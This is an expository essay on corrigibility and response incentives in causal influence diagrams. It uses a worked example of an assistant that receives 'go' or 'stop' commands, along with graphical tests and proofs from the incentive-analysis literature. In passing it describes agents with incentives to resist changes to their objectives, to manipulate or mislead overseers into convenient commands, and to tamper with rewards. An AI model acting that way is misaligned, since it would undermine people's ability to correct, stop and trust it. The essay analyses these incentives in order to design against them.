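# Response incentives and the requirement that AI agents follow human instructions without seeking to control them

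## Agents, commands and causal influence diagrams

A decision problem has a response incentive on some feature of an agent's surroundings when every optimal policy makes the agent's decision change with that feature. Researchers in AI safety and fairness use the concept to predict what an AI system will react to once it has been trained to do its task well. Fairness researchers usually worry about unwanted reactions, such as a hiring system's decision depending on an applicant's race. In safety, the aim is mostly to have systems react to human instructions, especially instructions to stop.

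Responding to instructions is not enough, because an agent can follow every instruction and still have an incentive to influence the person who gives them, for instance by misleading that person into giving more convenient ones. What must be true of an agent's objective and environment for it to follow human instructions without trying to control which instructions it gets?

### Corrigibility

AI safety researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets humans correct it or shut it down without interfering. The term goes back to *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which sets out four requirements. A corrigible system must at least tolerate its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably help. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least report that they have broken. And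 it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

Soares and colleagues did not expect any of this to arise by default. An agent that maximises some objective will usually score better on it by continuing to pursue it, so the agent has a reason to resist changes to the objective. They thought it a mistake to leave that reason in place and add penalties for deception, since the agent would then have cause to search for ways of shaping its programmers' beliefs that fall outside the penalty's definition of deception. They wanted designs in which the incentive never arises. On this view, assessing an agent requires examining its incentives as well as its behaviour.

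There is less agreement about how much corrigibility should forbid. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) defines it so that the agent may neither stop humans from pressing its shutdown button nor try to get the button pressed. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the ban on causing shutdown, because he does not assume that it is bad for an agent to encourage shutdown when its own actions would lead to catastrophe. (He also doubts that the standard arguments for shutdown resistance support fears of catastrophe without substantial further assumptions.) *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) cites a further requirement from earlier work, that the agent keep the human informed enough to request shutdown when it would help. Informing people changes what they ask for, so a ban on all influence over commands would forbid too much. A narrower requirement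 is that the agent have no incentive to control commands.

Developers' documents contain versions of both demands. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's rules for its models, says they should follow a chain of command that includes instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, and should not pursue the benefit of humanity autonomously. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models lists first that they should not undermine "appropriate human mechanisms to oversee AI". These documents state what the companies want. Which objective, in which environment, would give an agent reason to behave that way is a separate, largely causal question. Carey's (2024) Oxford thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, observes that saying an overseer can control a system presumably means that the overseer's instructions have some causal effect on what the system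 does.

### Nodes, arrows and an assistant that can be told to stop

A causal influence diagram shows such effects as nodes joined by arrows. Each arrow stands for a direct causal influence, and no path along the arrows returns to its starting point, which makes the diagram a directed acyclic graph. Unlike other causal graphs, it has three kinds of node. Chance nodes stand for facts about the world, decision nodes for the agent's choices, and utility nodes for the numbers that add up to the agent's objective. No arrows leave a utility node.

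Take an assistant with one task in front of it. The task may or may not be harmful, and the assistant cannot see which; call this chance node V. A human, who knows more, issues a command C, either "go" or "stop". The assistant then makes its decision D, to work or to halt. The utility U is +10 if it works and the task is harmless, −50 if it works and the task is harmful, and 0 if it halts. Four arrows connect these nodes:

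V → C, C → D, D → U, V → U.

An arrow into a decision, such as the one from C into D, is an information link, which marks something the agent knows when it chooses. The assistant knows only the command. V has no arrow into D, so the assistant can learn about harm only through the human.

The diagram has no arrow from C to U, so the assistant is not rewarded for obedience as such. If it follows commands, it does so because of the information they carry about the task. There is also no directed path (a chain of arrows all followed forwards) from D to C. The human gives the command before the assistant acts, so the assistant cannot influence it. This version of the example therefore guarantees the human's control over the command by construction, and only the assistant's response to it is in question.

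Information can flow both ways along a causal arrow, since rain is a reason to expect wet ground and wet ground is evidence of rain. Influence flows only forwards, as Everitt, Fox and colleagues stress in a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group. The command is evidence about harm in the same way that wet ground is evidence of rain. The assistant can infer something about V from C, although C has no effect on V.

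### Filling in the numbers

The diagram doesn't show how strong any influence is. A structural causal influence model, as *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines it, adds this information by giving every node except the decision a function. The function computes the node's value from the nodes with arrows into it and from one exogenous variable specific to that node. The exogenous variables stand for everything the diagram leaves out. They are independent of one another, and all the chance in the model comes from them.

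In the example, the exogenous variable behind V makes the task harmful with probability 0.1. The one behind C makes the human slip, also with probability 0.1. The human says "stop" to a harmful task and "go" to a harmless one, unless they slip, in which case they say the opposite. The function for U is the scoring rule already given, which is deterministic. These probabilities are invented for illustration, but they determine how often each combination occurs.

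| Task | Command | Probability | Utility of working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | "go" | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | +10 |
| Harmless | "stop" | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | +10 |
| Harmful | "stop" | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | −50 |
| Harmful | "go" | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | −50 |

Only D still lacks a function, and the agent supplies it. This function, called a policy, takes what the agent observes and returns a decision, possibly with some randomness. The assistant observes one of two commands and has two choices, so there are four possible policies without randomness.

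| Policy | On "go" | On "stop" | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the command | work | halt | 0.81 × 10 − 0.01 × 50 = 7.6 |
| Always work | work | work | 0.90 × 10 − 0.10 × 50 = 4.0 |
| Always halt | halt | halt | 0 |
| Do the opposite | halt | work | 0.09 × 10 − 0.09 × 50 = −3.6 |

An optimal policy has the highest possible expected utility, and here that policy is to follow the command. Randomising does not help, because a random mixture of these policies has an expected utility equal to a weighted average of theirs, which is below 7.6.

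After "stop", the task is as likely to be harmless as harmful (0.09 against 0.09), so working would bring an average of −20 and halting is better. After "go", the chance of harm is 0.01 out of 0.82, or about 1.2%, and working brings an average of about 9.3. The human's authority plays no part in this calculation. The assistant halts on "stop" because the command is evidence that the task is harmful, and halting might not be best if the human made more mistakes or less was at stake.

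### Changing the command from outside

Once a policy supplies the missing function, every node has one, and one can ask what would happen if some node took a different value. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose causal models this work builds on, writes such an intervention as do(X = x). The intervention replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the other functions unchanged, so X no longer depends on its usual causes but still affects the variables that depend on it.

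Suppose someone else seizes the keyboard and types "stop" regardless of the task. This intervention is written do(C = stop). The assistant follows its policy and halts every time, but the forced command gives no information about the task, so the probability that the task is harmful stays at 0.1. After an ordinary "stop", that probability is 0.5. Similarly, the assistant earns about 9.3 on average after an ordinary "go", but only 4 under do(C = go), because it then works on every task, good or bad.

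An assistant that knew about the intruder would do better to ignore the keyboard and always work. In the analysis, however, the agent chooses its policy before the intervention and cannot choose a new one afterwards, although its decision may well change under the existing policy. If it could choose a new policy, the analysis would describe how an agent behaves when it knows that commands are meaningless, which is not the relevant question for an assistant that takes orders.

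One can also ask the question about a single occasion. Suppose that the task is harmless and the human makes no slip. The command is "go", the assistant works and the utility is 10. If the command were set to "stop", with the task and every other exogenous factor unchanged, the assistant would halt and the utility would be 0. Counterfactual comparisons like this are the reason for having functions and exogenous variables, because probabilities of commands and decisions are not enough to determine what would have happened on that same occasion.

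### Why statistics alone will not do

Even if an assistant tends to halt when people say "stop", it may not be responding to the command. In a variation on the example, the human reads a gauge that is wrong one time in ten and always passes on the reading. One assistant follows the human's commands, while a second reads the gauge directly and receives nothing from the human. Both halt on every "stop" and work on every "go", so a log of commands and decisions would look the same for either. If the human then says "stop" for some other reason while the gauge shows that all is well, the first assistant halts but the second carries on working. No one could have predicted this difference from the log, because it contains no case in which the command changed and the gauge did not.

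The direction of an arrow matters for the same reason. Everitt and colleagues give two diagrams that differ in one reversed arrow and agree on every joint probability under every policy, but only the one with the true direction correctly shows what an optimal agent responds to. In the assistant's case, the arrow V → C can be reversed to C → V without changing any joint probability if the command is "stop" with probability 0.18 and the task is harmful with probability 0.5 after "stop" and about 0.012 after "go". The diagrams differ when an intervention makes the task harmful. In the true diagram, the human notices and says "stop" 90% of the time, so the assistant halts 90% of the time. In the reversed diagram, the intervention on V does not affect the command, so the assistant still halts only 18% of the time.

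Ordinary influence diagrams, from which causal influence diagrams were developed, do not solve the problem. As Carey explains, they specify causal relations only between a decision and what lies downstream of it, and a command lies upstream. Using the fully causal version requires knowing which way the arrows run, and a mistaken arrow can lead to a mistaken prediction. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, but reply that causal relations often follow directly from design choices about the agent and its objective. That seems fair for the link from C to D, which an engineer builds, but less reassuring for the link from V to C, which depends on a person's judgement.

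### Where the approach comes from

Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, a field that aimed to help people make better decisions. Ronald Howard published a theory of the value of information in 1966, and he and James Matheson were among those who developed the diagrams over the next two decades. Pearl's work supplied interventions and counterfactuals, and Philip Dawid combined these with influence diagrams in 2002, in what he called a functional influence diagram. According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), Daphne Koller and Brian Milch separately extended influence diagrams to several agents, which connected the diagrams to game theory.

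Influence diagrams were traditionally used to help a decision-maker find the best policy. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues applied them to AI systems in the first of two preprints that they later combined into *Agent Incentives*. They assumed that training would push a machine learning system towards the best policy, and asked what the system would then respond to and try to influence. Two of them, Ryan Carey of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Tom Everitt of DeepMind, founded a working group on the subject. Researchers have since applied the framework to reward tampering, in which a system alters its own reward function, and to recommendation systems that might polarise their users' politics.

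*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls this kind of analysis descriptive because it uses a causal graph to derive the incentives an agent already has. The paper instead aims to install a mechanism in a running system and measure whether behaviour changes. The label is accurate, but the analysis also depends on the agent's policy being optimal. The table of policies predicts an obedient assistant only if training finds the policy worth 7.6. If training stopped at "always work", worth 4, the assistant would ignore the command, even with the same diagram and objective.

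## What a response incentive is

In the running example, the assistant reaches its best score of 7.6 only by letting the command determine whether it works. Everitt and colleagues call this kind of dependence a response incentive. A variable X has a response incentive if all optimal policies respond to X. A policy responds to X if some intervention do(X = x) changes the agent's decision under some setting of the exogenous variables.

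Let ε be one setting of the exogenous variables, which fixes the outcome of every chance event. D(ε) is the agent's decision under ε, and Dₓ(ε) is its decision under ε after the intervention do(X = x). The policy responds to X if Dₓ(ε) ≠ D(ε) for some x and some ε. X may be any chance node, including one the agent never observes.

A policy needs to do very little to count as responding. An assistant that halted on "stop" once in a million times and otherwise ignored the command would respond to it, and so would one that always did the opposite. A response incentive is much harder to establish because it requires all optimal policies to respond, so a single optimal policy that ignores X rules it out.

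### The command is worth 3.6

An assistant that could not see the command would do best to always work, which earns 4. An assistant that sees the command can earn 7.6, which is 3.6 more.

The assistant works under either policy when the human says "go", so the whole gain comes from the 18% of occasions when the human says "stop". Half of the tasks it then abandons are harmless, so it loses 0.09 × 10 = 0.9. The other half are harmful, so it avoids a loss of 0.09 × 50 = 4.5, for a net gain of 3.6.

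A command has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. Here the only optimal policy is to follow the command, because both commands occur and a policy that sometimes departs from them does worse. Under this policy, do(C = stop) makes the assistant halt on occasions when it would have worked, so the command has a response incentive.

The assistant also responds to V, the harmfulness of the task, even though it cannot see V. Suppose the task is harmless. If the human makes no slip, do(V = harmful) would lead the human to say "stop" and the assistant to halt. If the human slips, they say "stop" to the harmless task but would have said "go" to a harmful one, so the same intervention would wrongly make the assistant proceed. The definition counts both as responses.

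In their post for the working group, Everitt and colleagues give an everyday example of a decision that responds to something unseen. Mr Jones decides whether to water his lawn after reading a weather forecast. His decision responds to the forecast, and also to the weather if the forecast reflects changes in it. It does not respond to the groundwater level, because no chain of causes leads from the groundwater to his decision.

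### Why the policy stays fixed

The post calls these changes "post-policy interventions" because the agent cannot choose a new policy in reply to them. If it could choose a new one, the assistant would work under any forced command, so the command would have no response incentive, even though the assistant follows it every day.

For V, the error would be in the other direction. After do(V = harmful), the best new policy is always to halt, and after do(V = harmless), it is always to work. This is true even for an assistant that observes nothing, so such an assistant would count as responding to something it could not detect. With a fixed policy, a change in V can affect the decision only along the arrows of the diagram, by changing something the assistant observes.

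Fixing the policy also avoids a problem that arises when there are other agents. Measuring the value of a piece of information means comparing an environment where the agent has it with one where it doesn't, and other agents may behave differently in the two. As Everitt and colleagues point out, an adversary who knows that the agent is well informed might become more cautious, and extra information can even lower the agent's expected utility. A response incentive doesn't require this comparison, because nobody's information changes before the policies are in place.

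### Why all optimal policies must respond

Suppose the assistant can do its task by either of two equally good methods, and it also sees the day of the week. One optimal policy uses the first method on weekdays and the second at weekends. This policy responds to the day, but using the first method every day would also be optimal, so the day has no response incentive. If a response incentive required only one optimal policy to respond, almost anything the assistant could see would have one whenever two options tied.

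When a command has a response incentive, an assistant that ignores commands is not optimal. Without that incentive, some optimal policy ignores the command, but others may still follow it, so one cannot conclude from the lack of a response incentive which of these policies training will produce.

The definition covers a single decision, but a real assistant makes many. To handle this, the post suggests either assuming that every decision except one follows a fixed policy, or treating the choice of the entire policy as one decision. The second approach works only when there is a single agent, and it doesn't show which of the agent's decisions an incentive belongs to.

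### Responding to a variable and benefiting from seeing it

The definition developed from an older concept, materiality. An observation is material if deleting its link to the decision lowers the highest expected utility the agent can achieve. The command is material because deleting its link lowers that maximum from 7.6 to 4. In decision analysis, as Carey explains, anyone solving an influence diagram can disregard immaterial observations and search a much smaller set of policies.

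Materiality applies only to variables the agent observes. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to extend it to other variables. The first is value of information, which a variable has if it would be material once the agent could see it. In the running example, V has value of information because an assistant that saw V would work on exactly the harmless tasks and earn 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is 1.4 more than the command allows. The second is the response incentive, which covers every variable that influences the decision under all optimal policies, whether or not the agent observes it.

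A command can have value of information but no response incentive if nothing the agent observes carries information about it. Suppose the line between the human and the assistant is cut. The human still gives commands, and they would still be worth 3.6 to an assistant that received them, so the command has value of information. But the assistant now works every time, whatever the human says, so the command has no response incentive. A test for value of information would not detect this problem.

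A variable can also have a response incentive when observing it directly wouldn't help the assistant. Suppose the human presses one of two keys, and each key always displays its own word on a screen that the assistant reads. Changing the key changes the word, which changes the assistant's decision, so the key has a response incentive. Telling the assistant which key the human pressed wouldn't help, because it already knows from the word.

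The first paper in this line of work, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), did not make the distinction. It defined an "observation incentive" as a positive value of information. In one example, a system recommends a daily calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. It sees the user's step count but cannot measure physical activity directly. The system has an observation incentive for physical activity because knowing the user's activity level would improve the recommendation. It has no such incentive for an estimate of walking distance computed from the step count alone, because the estimate adds nothing to what the system already sees.

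*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) argues that this definition overstates the incentives that shape an agent's policy. Under that definition, a pilot would have an observation incentive for altitude even if the altitude sensors were broken. The paper instead proposes the response incentive, which applies only to changes that an agent can respond to and has an interest in responding to. In its example, a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test decides whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer has seen the reviews of a recent paper, but they are irrelevant to the decision. Whether students will fall ill is relevant, but the lecturer cannot find out in advance. Of the three variables in the example, only the number of graduate students in the class has a response incentive, because it is relevant and the lecturer knows it.

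The 2021 paper kept both concepts and went back to the older name, value of information, for the first. That seems right, because they answer different questions for someone designing an assistant. Value of information shows which extra inputs would improve the assistant's performance, while a response incentive shows whether a change in the human's instruction reaches its behaviour. (Some older papers on influence diagrams use "responsiveness" for the reverse relation, in which the agent's decision affects a variable.)

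### Responses and correlations

The assistant that reads the gauge makes decisions that match the human's commands without responding to them. A decision can also respond to a variable with which it has no correlation. Suppose, in a separate example, that the human is equally likely to want the assistant to work or to halt, and that the assistant earns 1 for doing as the human wants and 0 otherwise. The human encrypts the instruction with a random key. A key of 0 leaves the message unchanged, and a key of 1 swaps "go" and "stop". The assistant sees both the key and the encrypted message, so it can decrypt the instruction and earn 1 every time.

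Someone who saw only the encrypted messages could not predict what the assistant would do, since it works half the time whether the encrypted message reads "go" or "stop". But if an intruder changed the message without changing the key, the assistant would always make the opposite decision. The encrypted message therefore has a response incentive, even though it is uncorrelated with the assistant's decision.

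The key is material, because without it the assistant could only guess, earning 0.5 on average. But the key has no response incentive, because its two effects on the decision cancel. If someone changes the key before the human encrypts the instruction, the encrypted message changes with it, so the assistant decrypts the same instruction and makes the same decision.

This case qualifies a remark in Carey's thesis, which calls materiality a special case of response incentives. The remark is true of diagrams, in that if some model with a given diagram makes an observation material, then some model with that diagram, perhaps a different one, gives the observation a response incentive. Within a single model, an observation can be material without having a response incentive, as with the key. This cannot happen if the observation has no effect on anything else the agent sees. The command in the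 running example is the assistant's only observation, so it has either both properties or neither.

### Several variables at once

Carey's 2024 thesis widens the definition in two ways. (The 2020 preprint now appears online under the title of the relevant chapter, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*.) First, the thesis allows soft interventions, which replace a variable's function with another function instead of a constant. Replacing the human with a more careless colleague is a soft intervention on the command. Soft interventions are convenient for describing realistic changes, but allowing them does not alter which variables have response incentives. On any one occasion the colleague gives a particular command, and forcing that command from outside would have had the same effect on the assistant.

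The second change, which has more effect, is that the thesis allows a response incentive to belong to a set of variables. A set has one if every optimal policy responds to some joint change in its variables. Suppose the assistant receives each command twice, once by voice and once in writing, and the two copies always agree. One optimal policy uses only the voice copy, and another uses only the written one. Neither copy has a response incentive by itself, and neither is material, because the assistant could do equally well without it. But every optimal policy responds when both copies change together, so the pair has a response incentive. An engineer who analysed each channel separately could wrongly conclude that the assistant has no reason to follow commands.

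If the voice command is "go" and the text command is "stop", an optimal policy may do anything. The two copies never differ in the model, so what the assistant does in that case has no effect on its expected utility.

### Commands that nobody gives

An optimal policy can also respond to "stop" in any way if the human never says it. If the human no longer checks tasks and says "go" every time, always working and following the command both earn 4, since the assistant works every time under either policy. Both policies are optimal and one of them ignores the command, so the command has no response incentive. One can still consider do(C = stop) in this model, but the assistant might halt or carry on working, depending on which of the two policies training produced.

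In cases between this one and the original example, the incentive exists but may be weak. If the human checks a randomly chosen fraction q of the tasks and the system sends "go" for the others, following the command earns 7.6 on the checked tasks and 4 on the rest, or 4 + 3.6q on average. Always working still earns 4, so the command has a response incentive for every q above zero. If the human checks one task in a thousand, following commands earns only 0.0036 more than ignoring them, which is less than a thousandth of the total. An optimal agent would still follow them, but an ordinary training process might not produce an agent that does. The definition doesn't distinguish this assistant from the original one, which earns 3.6 more by following the command.

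Holding drills, in which the human sometimes says "stop" for practice, would make things worse in this example. If the human says "stop" at random and at no other time, the command carries no information about harm. Working after "stop" then earns 4 on average and halting earns 0, so every optimal policy keeps working. Without the drills, at least some optimal policies would have halted. Drills would help only if the developers also changed the objective so that the assistant earns more by halting when told to, or mixed the drills with enough genuine warnings.

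A further problem arises when a model has more than two commands, because a response incentive on the command guarantees only that some change of command changes the decision. Suppose the human uses "go" and "stop", as in the original example, and also has a third command, "shut down for good", which nobody has ever needed. The command variable has a response incentive because every optimal policy treats "go" and "stop" differently, but some optimal policies treat "shut down for good" exactly like "go". A response incentive may therefore fail to cover emergency instructions that people hope never to use.

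## Finding response incentives in the diagram

Checking for a response incentive by the definition requires finding every optimal policy, which depends on the model's probabilities and utilities. In a real system, nobody knows how often the overseer will make mistakes or exactly how much harm a bad task would do, but an engineer may well know which parts of the system affect which others. Everitt and colleagues therefore asked how much one can learn from the diagram's arrows alone. A diagram admits a response incentive on a variable if at least one model with that diagram has the incentive. Their theorem gives a test for this that uses no probabilities or utilities.

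A decision can respond to a variable only if changes in that variable reach the decision along the arrows. They must also reach it through a useful observation, because an optimal agent can ignore an observation that carries no information about its utility. Most of the task is using the arrows to determine which observations are useful.

### Chains, forks and colliders

The tool for this is d-separation, a rule Verma and Pearl published in 1988. It determines when learning one variable can give information about another, if the values of certain other variables are already known. Information can travel along a path in either direction, but whether it gets past a node depends on how the arrows meet there.

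In a chain, the arrows run through the middle node, as in harm → command → decision. The assistant halts on 90% of harmful tasks and 10% of harmless ones, so knowing whether a task is harmful helps an onlooker predict the decision. Once the onlooker has heard the command, knowing about the harm doesn't improve the prediction, because the assistant acts on the command alone.

In a fork, the arrows run outwards from the middle variable. The assistant that reads a gauge for itself is an example, with the path command ← gauge → decision. The command predicts this assistant's decision only because both depend on the gauge, so someone who can see the gauge learns nothing more about the decision from the command. Knowing the middle variable closes the path in both chains and forks.

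A collider is a node where two arrows on a path meet. Unlike the other nodes on a path, it blocks the path until its value, or the value of something downstream of it, is known. For example, when the human encrypts an instruction with a random key, the arrows run instruction → message ← key. The key alone reveals nothing about the instruction, but someone who also has the message, or a copy of it from a log, can use the key to recover the instruction completely.

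A set of variables Z d-separates two variables if it closes every path between them. Z closes a path if it contains an endpoint of the path or a chain or fork node on it. Z also closes a path that has a collider if Z contains neither the collider nor anything downstream of it. If Z d-separates two variables, they are independent given Z in every model with that diagram. Otherwise they are d-connected, and they are dependent given Z in at least one such model.

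### Observations the agent can do without

An observation X is nonrequisite if it satisfies

X ⊥ Uᴰ | (Paᴰ ∪ {D}) ∖ {X}.

Here Paᴰ is the set of the agent's observations, Uᴰ is the set of utility nodes downstream of the decision, and ⊥ stands for d-separation. The condition means that, given the decision and the agent's other observations, X provides no further information about any utility the decision can affect. Utilities that the decision cannot affect don't count, since they give the agent no reason to prefer one action to another. Any observation that fails this condition is requisite.

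Fagiuoli and Zaffalon proposed this criterion in 1998, and Everitt and colleagues build their test for response incentives on it:

1. For each observation, check whether it is nonrequisite.
2. Delete the information link from every nonrequisite observation to the decision. The diagram that remains is the minimal reduction.
3. Look for a directed path from X to D in the minimal reduction.

The original diagram admits a response incentive on X if and only if step 3 finds a path. In a 2020 preprint, Carey and colleagues give an equivalent test that doesn't require deleting anything. It checks for an observation that is X itself or lies downstream of X, and that is d-connected, given the decision and the other observations, to a utility downstream of the decision. This test is quicker for checking a single variable.

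### The assistant and the colour of its interface

Suppose that the assistant can also see the colour of its interface, B, which is blue or grey. A colleague chose the colour according to taste, T. The diagram now has six arrows:

V → C, C → D, D → U, V → U, T → B, B → D.

The command is requisite because the path C ← V → U is open. This path runs through a fork at V, which the assistant cannot see. The path C → D → U is closed, because D is a chain node in the conditioning set.

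For the colour, the path B → D → U is closed in the same way. The longer path B → D ← C ← V → U is also closed. D is a collider on this path, so conditioning on D opens the path at that node, because the assistant's decision and the colour could together hint at the command. But the assistant already knows the command, and conditioning on C, a chain node, closes the path. The colour is therefore nonrequisite, and step 2 deletes the arrow B → D.

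| Variable | Path to D in the minimal reduction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| V, harmfulness of the task | V → C → D | Response incentive possible |
| C, the command | C → D | Response incentive possible |
| B, colour of the interface | None | No model has one |
| T, the colleague's taste | None | No model has one |

The two remaining nodes, D and U, are not chance nodes and need no verdict.

The diagram admits no response incentive on the colour because it has no arrow from the colour to the command. Suppose that grey screens are hard to read, so that the human slips 40% of the time on grey and 10% on blue. This adds an arrow B → C, which creates the path B → C ← V → U. The assistant knows the command, which is a collider on this path, so the path is open and the colour becomes requisite. The diagram now admits response incentives on both the colour and the colleague's taste.

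The colour is useful because it helps the assistant judge how far to trust the human, even though it contains no information about the task. On a blue screen, following the command earns 7.6, as before. On a grey screen, it earns 0.9 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.4 × 50 = 3.4, which is less than the 4 from always working. If half the screens are grey, an assistant that sees the colour can earn 5.8 on average by following commands on blue screens and ignoring them on grey ones. An assistant that cannot see the colour does best to follow every command, and earns 5.5.

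### Why the absence of a path is conclusive

Carey calls a graphical test sound if, whenever it rules out an incentive for a diagram, no model with that diagram has that incentive. To prove that this test is sound, we take any model and any optimal policy π*, and build from them an optimal policy that uses only the requisite observations.

Each nonrequisite observation is d-separated from the downstream utilities given the decision and all the other observations. This shows that the agent can spare any one of them, but the proof has to drop them all at once. For probabilities in general, that inference fails. When the assistant receives each command by voice and in writing, it can spare either copy, but losing both costs it 3.6. D-separation has no such exception: if two observations are each d-separated from the utilities given the other, then the pair is too. To see why, imagine an open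 path from a utility to one of the two, and stop at whichever it reaches first. This shorter path doesn't pass through the other observation, so conditioning on the other cannot close it, which contradicts the assumption. (The test counts the voice and written copies as requisite, since nothing in the arrows shows that they always agree.)

So the nonrequisite observations, taken together, are independent of the downstream utilities given the decision and the requisite observations. For each combination r of requisite observations, we choose values n(r) for the nonrequisite ones that can occur together with r. The new policy uses only r and does what π* would do given r and n(r). In the first version of the colour example, such a policy could treat every screen as blue.

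The new policy is also optimal. Given r, an action's expected downstream utility does not depend on the nonrequisite observations, so the same actions are best whatever those observations are. Because r and n(r) do occur together, π* must choose one of these best actions in that case, and the new policy chooses the same action. Utilities that are not downstream of the decision are the same under every policy.

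Everitt and colleagues' version of this step has a gap, because it picks one set of values for the nonrequisite observations and uses it for every r. Suppose a light on the console always repeats the command, so that the light is nonrequisite, and the value picked for it is "go". The command "stop" never occurs with a "go" light, so an optimal π* might do anything in that case, including work. The new policy would then work on every command and earn 4 instead of 7.6. Choosing the values separately for each r fixes this, so the theorem still holds.

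Since the new policy ignores nonrequisite observations, deleting their links doesn't affect it. If the minimal reduction has no directed path from X to D, a change in X cannot affect the decision, so Dₓ(ε) = D(ε) for every x and every ε. At least one optimal policy therefore does not respond to X, so X has no response incentive. The argument doesn't depend on particular probabilities or utilities, so the result holds for every model with the diagram.

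### Why a path is enough for some model

Carey calls a test complete if it rules out an incentive whenever the diagram alone is enough to rule it out. This test is complete if every diagram with a path has some model in which all optimal policies respond to X.

This does not follow from d-separation alone, which guarantees only that any requisite observation is dependent on a downstream utility in at least one model. An observation is useful only if it can change which action is best, and dependence does not ensure that. Suppose the assistant can see what kind of contract it is working under. Under one kind, working earns 4 for certain, and under the other it earns 14 or −6 with equal probability. The contract affects the distribution of utility but not its average, so an agent that maximises expected utility gains nothing by looking. Even a difference in averages may not help. If working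 earned 8 under one contract and 4 under the other, and halting earned 0, the assistant would work under both.

Everitt and colleagues therefore construct a model in which it does. Their construction is easiest to follow in the original four-node diagram. Let V be a fair coin flip, +1 or −1, and let the command copy it. The assistant's decision D can be −1, 0 or +1, and the utility is V × D. Every optimal policy copies the command, which gives a utility of 1 every time. Now suppose an intervention sets the command to 0, a value it never otherwise takes. The command then gives no information about the coin, so V × D averages 0 whatever the policy. An optimal policy's usual decisions would still give an average utility of 1, so the intervention must change at least some of them.

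Paths with colliders take more work, and the construction for them resembles encryption. Let W be a requisite observation, and suppose its open path to the utility passes through m colliders. At each place where the path forks, put an independent fair coin flip, S₀, S₁, …, Sₘ, again +1 or −1. Each collider multiplies the flips on either side of it, and another of the agent's observations, Oᵢ, receives the product. W reveals S₀, and the utility is Sₘ × D. To earn 1, the agent has to work out Sₘ, which it can do by multiplying everything it sees:

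W × O₁ × … × Oₘ = S₀ × (S₀S₁) × (S₁S₂) × … × (Sₘ₋₁Sₘ) = Sₘ.

Every flip except the last appears twice and cancels, because its square is 1. Without W, the remaining observations show only whether neighbouring flips agree, so Sₘ is equally likely to be +1 or −1. With one collider, this is the encrypted instruction, with W as the key, O₁ as the message and S₁ as the instruction.

Finally, the proof brings in X, which is either upstream of W or W itself. In the standard case, X equals 1 and multiplies the signal on its way to W, so do(X = 0) removes the signal and forces the decision to change. The proof sets all unused nodes to 0 and adjusts the functions where two of the named nodes are the same.

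Nielsen and Jensen attempted a completeness proof for requisite observations in 1999, but Everitt and colleagues find two faults in it. In the proof, an observation X is requisite if it is d-connected to the downstream utilities given all the observations, including X but not D. Read literally, this condition never holds, because a path is closed when one of its endpoints is in the conditioning set. The assistant's command, which is worth 3.6, would therefore be classed as useless. Removing X from the set without adding D would cause the opposite error, because the path X → D → U would then be open for every observation, including the irrelevant colour.

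The second fault is in the argument, where Nielsen and Jensen inferred that an observation was requisite because the distribution of utility depended on it. The contracts show that this inference is invalid. Everitt and colleagues believe theirs is the first correct proof. After their first preprint appeared, two other groups (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim; Lee and Bareinboim) independently proved the completeness result for value of information in 2020.

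### What a verdict is worth

If the command has no path to the decision in the minimal reduction, some optimal policy ignores it, whatever the payoffs and however reliable the human is. A designer who wants the agent to follow commands can reject such a design from the diagram alone. The simplest case is the cut line between the human and the assistant. A less obvious one is an assistant that already knows whatever the command would tell it. Retraining the same system on better data wouldn't fix either case, because the problem is in the structure of the diagram.

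A path gives much weaker assurance. It shows that some model with the diagram has a response incentive, which may not be the model the designer is building. If every screen were grey, the assistant's diagram would still have a path from the command to the decision, but the only optimal policy would be to work regardless of the command. Similarly, in the model where the encryption key takes two values, its effects cancel and it has no response incentive. In the constructed model, the key has a third setting, 0, that blanks the message, so every optimal policy responds to it. Because the two models share one diagram, the test must give the same result for both. The test can therefore reject a design, but certifying one would require the model's numbers.

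Carey says that nobody has established how often a possible response incentive is actually present, and suggests adapting a 1995 result by Meek, which shows that d-connected variables are dependent in almost all models. The running example suggests that no equally strong result can hold for response incentives, because models without the incentive are not rare exceptions. D-connected variables become independent only when the numbers in the model cancel exactly, so a tiny change in them restores the dependence. But the command has no response incentive at any slip rate between about 36% and 64%, because always working is optimal throughout that range.

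Carey also extends the test to sets of variables. A diagram admits a response incentive on a set if any member of the set has a path to the decision in the minimal reduction. When a diagram has several decisions, an analyst can still use the test to rule out incentives one decision at a time by treating the other decisions as chance nodes.

The procedure needs only the arrows, so a computer can carry it out. PyCID, an open-source Python library, implements causal influence diagrams, and Carey notes that it can also automate the analysis of diagrams with several agents. Because the test is complete for a single decision, no program that uses only the diagram can correctly rule out more response incentives in that case than the test does.

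### What the analyst has to know

All of this assumes that the diagram is right. In the colour example, an analyst who didn't realise that grey screens cause slips would leave out the arrow B → C and wrongly conclude that the assistant has no reason to respond to the colour.

An analyst who is unsure whether one chance node affects another should draw the arrow. A function can ignore one of its inputs, so a diagram with an unnecessary arrow still covers the true model, and a finding of "no path" remains valid, although the test may rule out fewer response incentives. This advice does not apply to information links. If the analyst mistakenly draws a link from the gauge to the assistant's decision, the human's command, which is based on the gauge, will look redundant even though it is the assistant's only source of information.

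The test can also be unnecessary when people have abundant experimental data, since, as Carey points out, they might measure the property of interest directly. It is most useful when people know what influences what but not by how much, as is common when they are designing a system.

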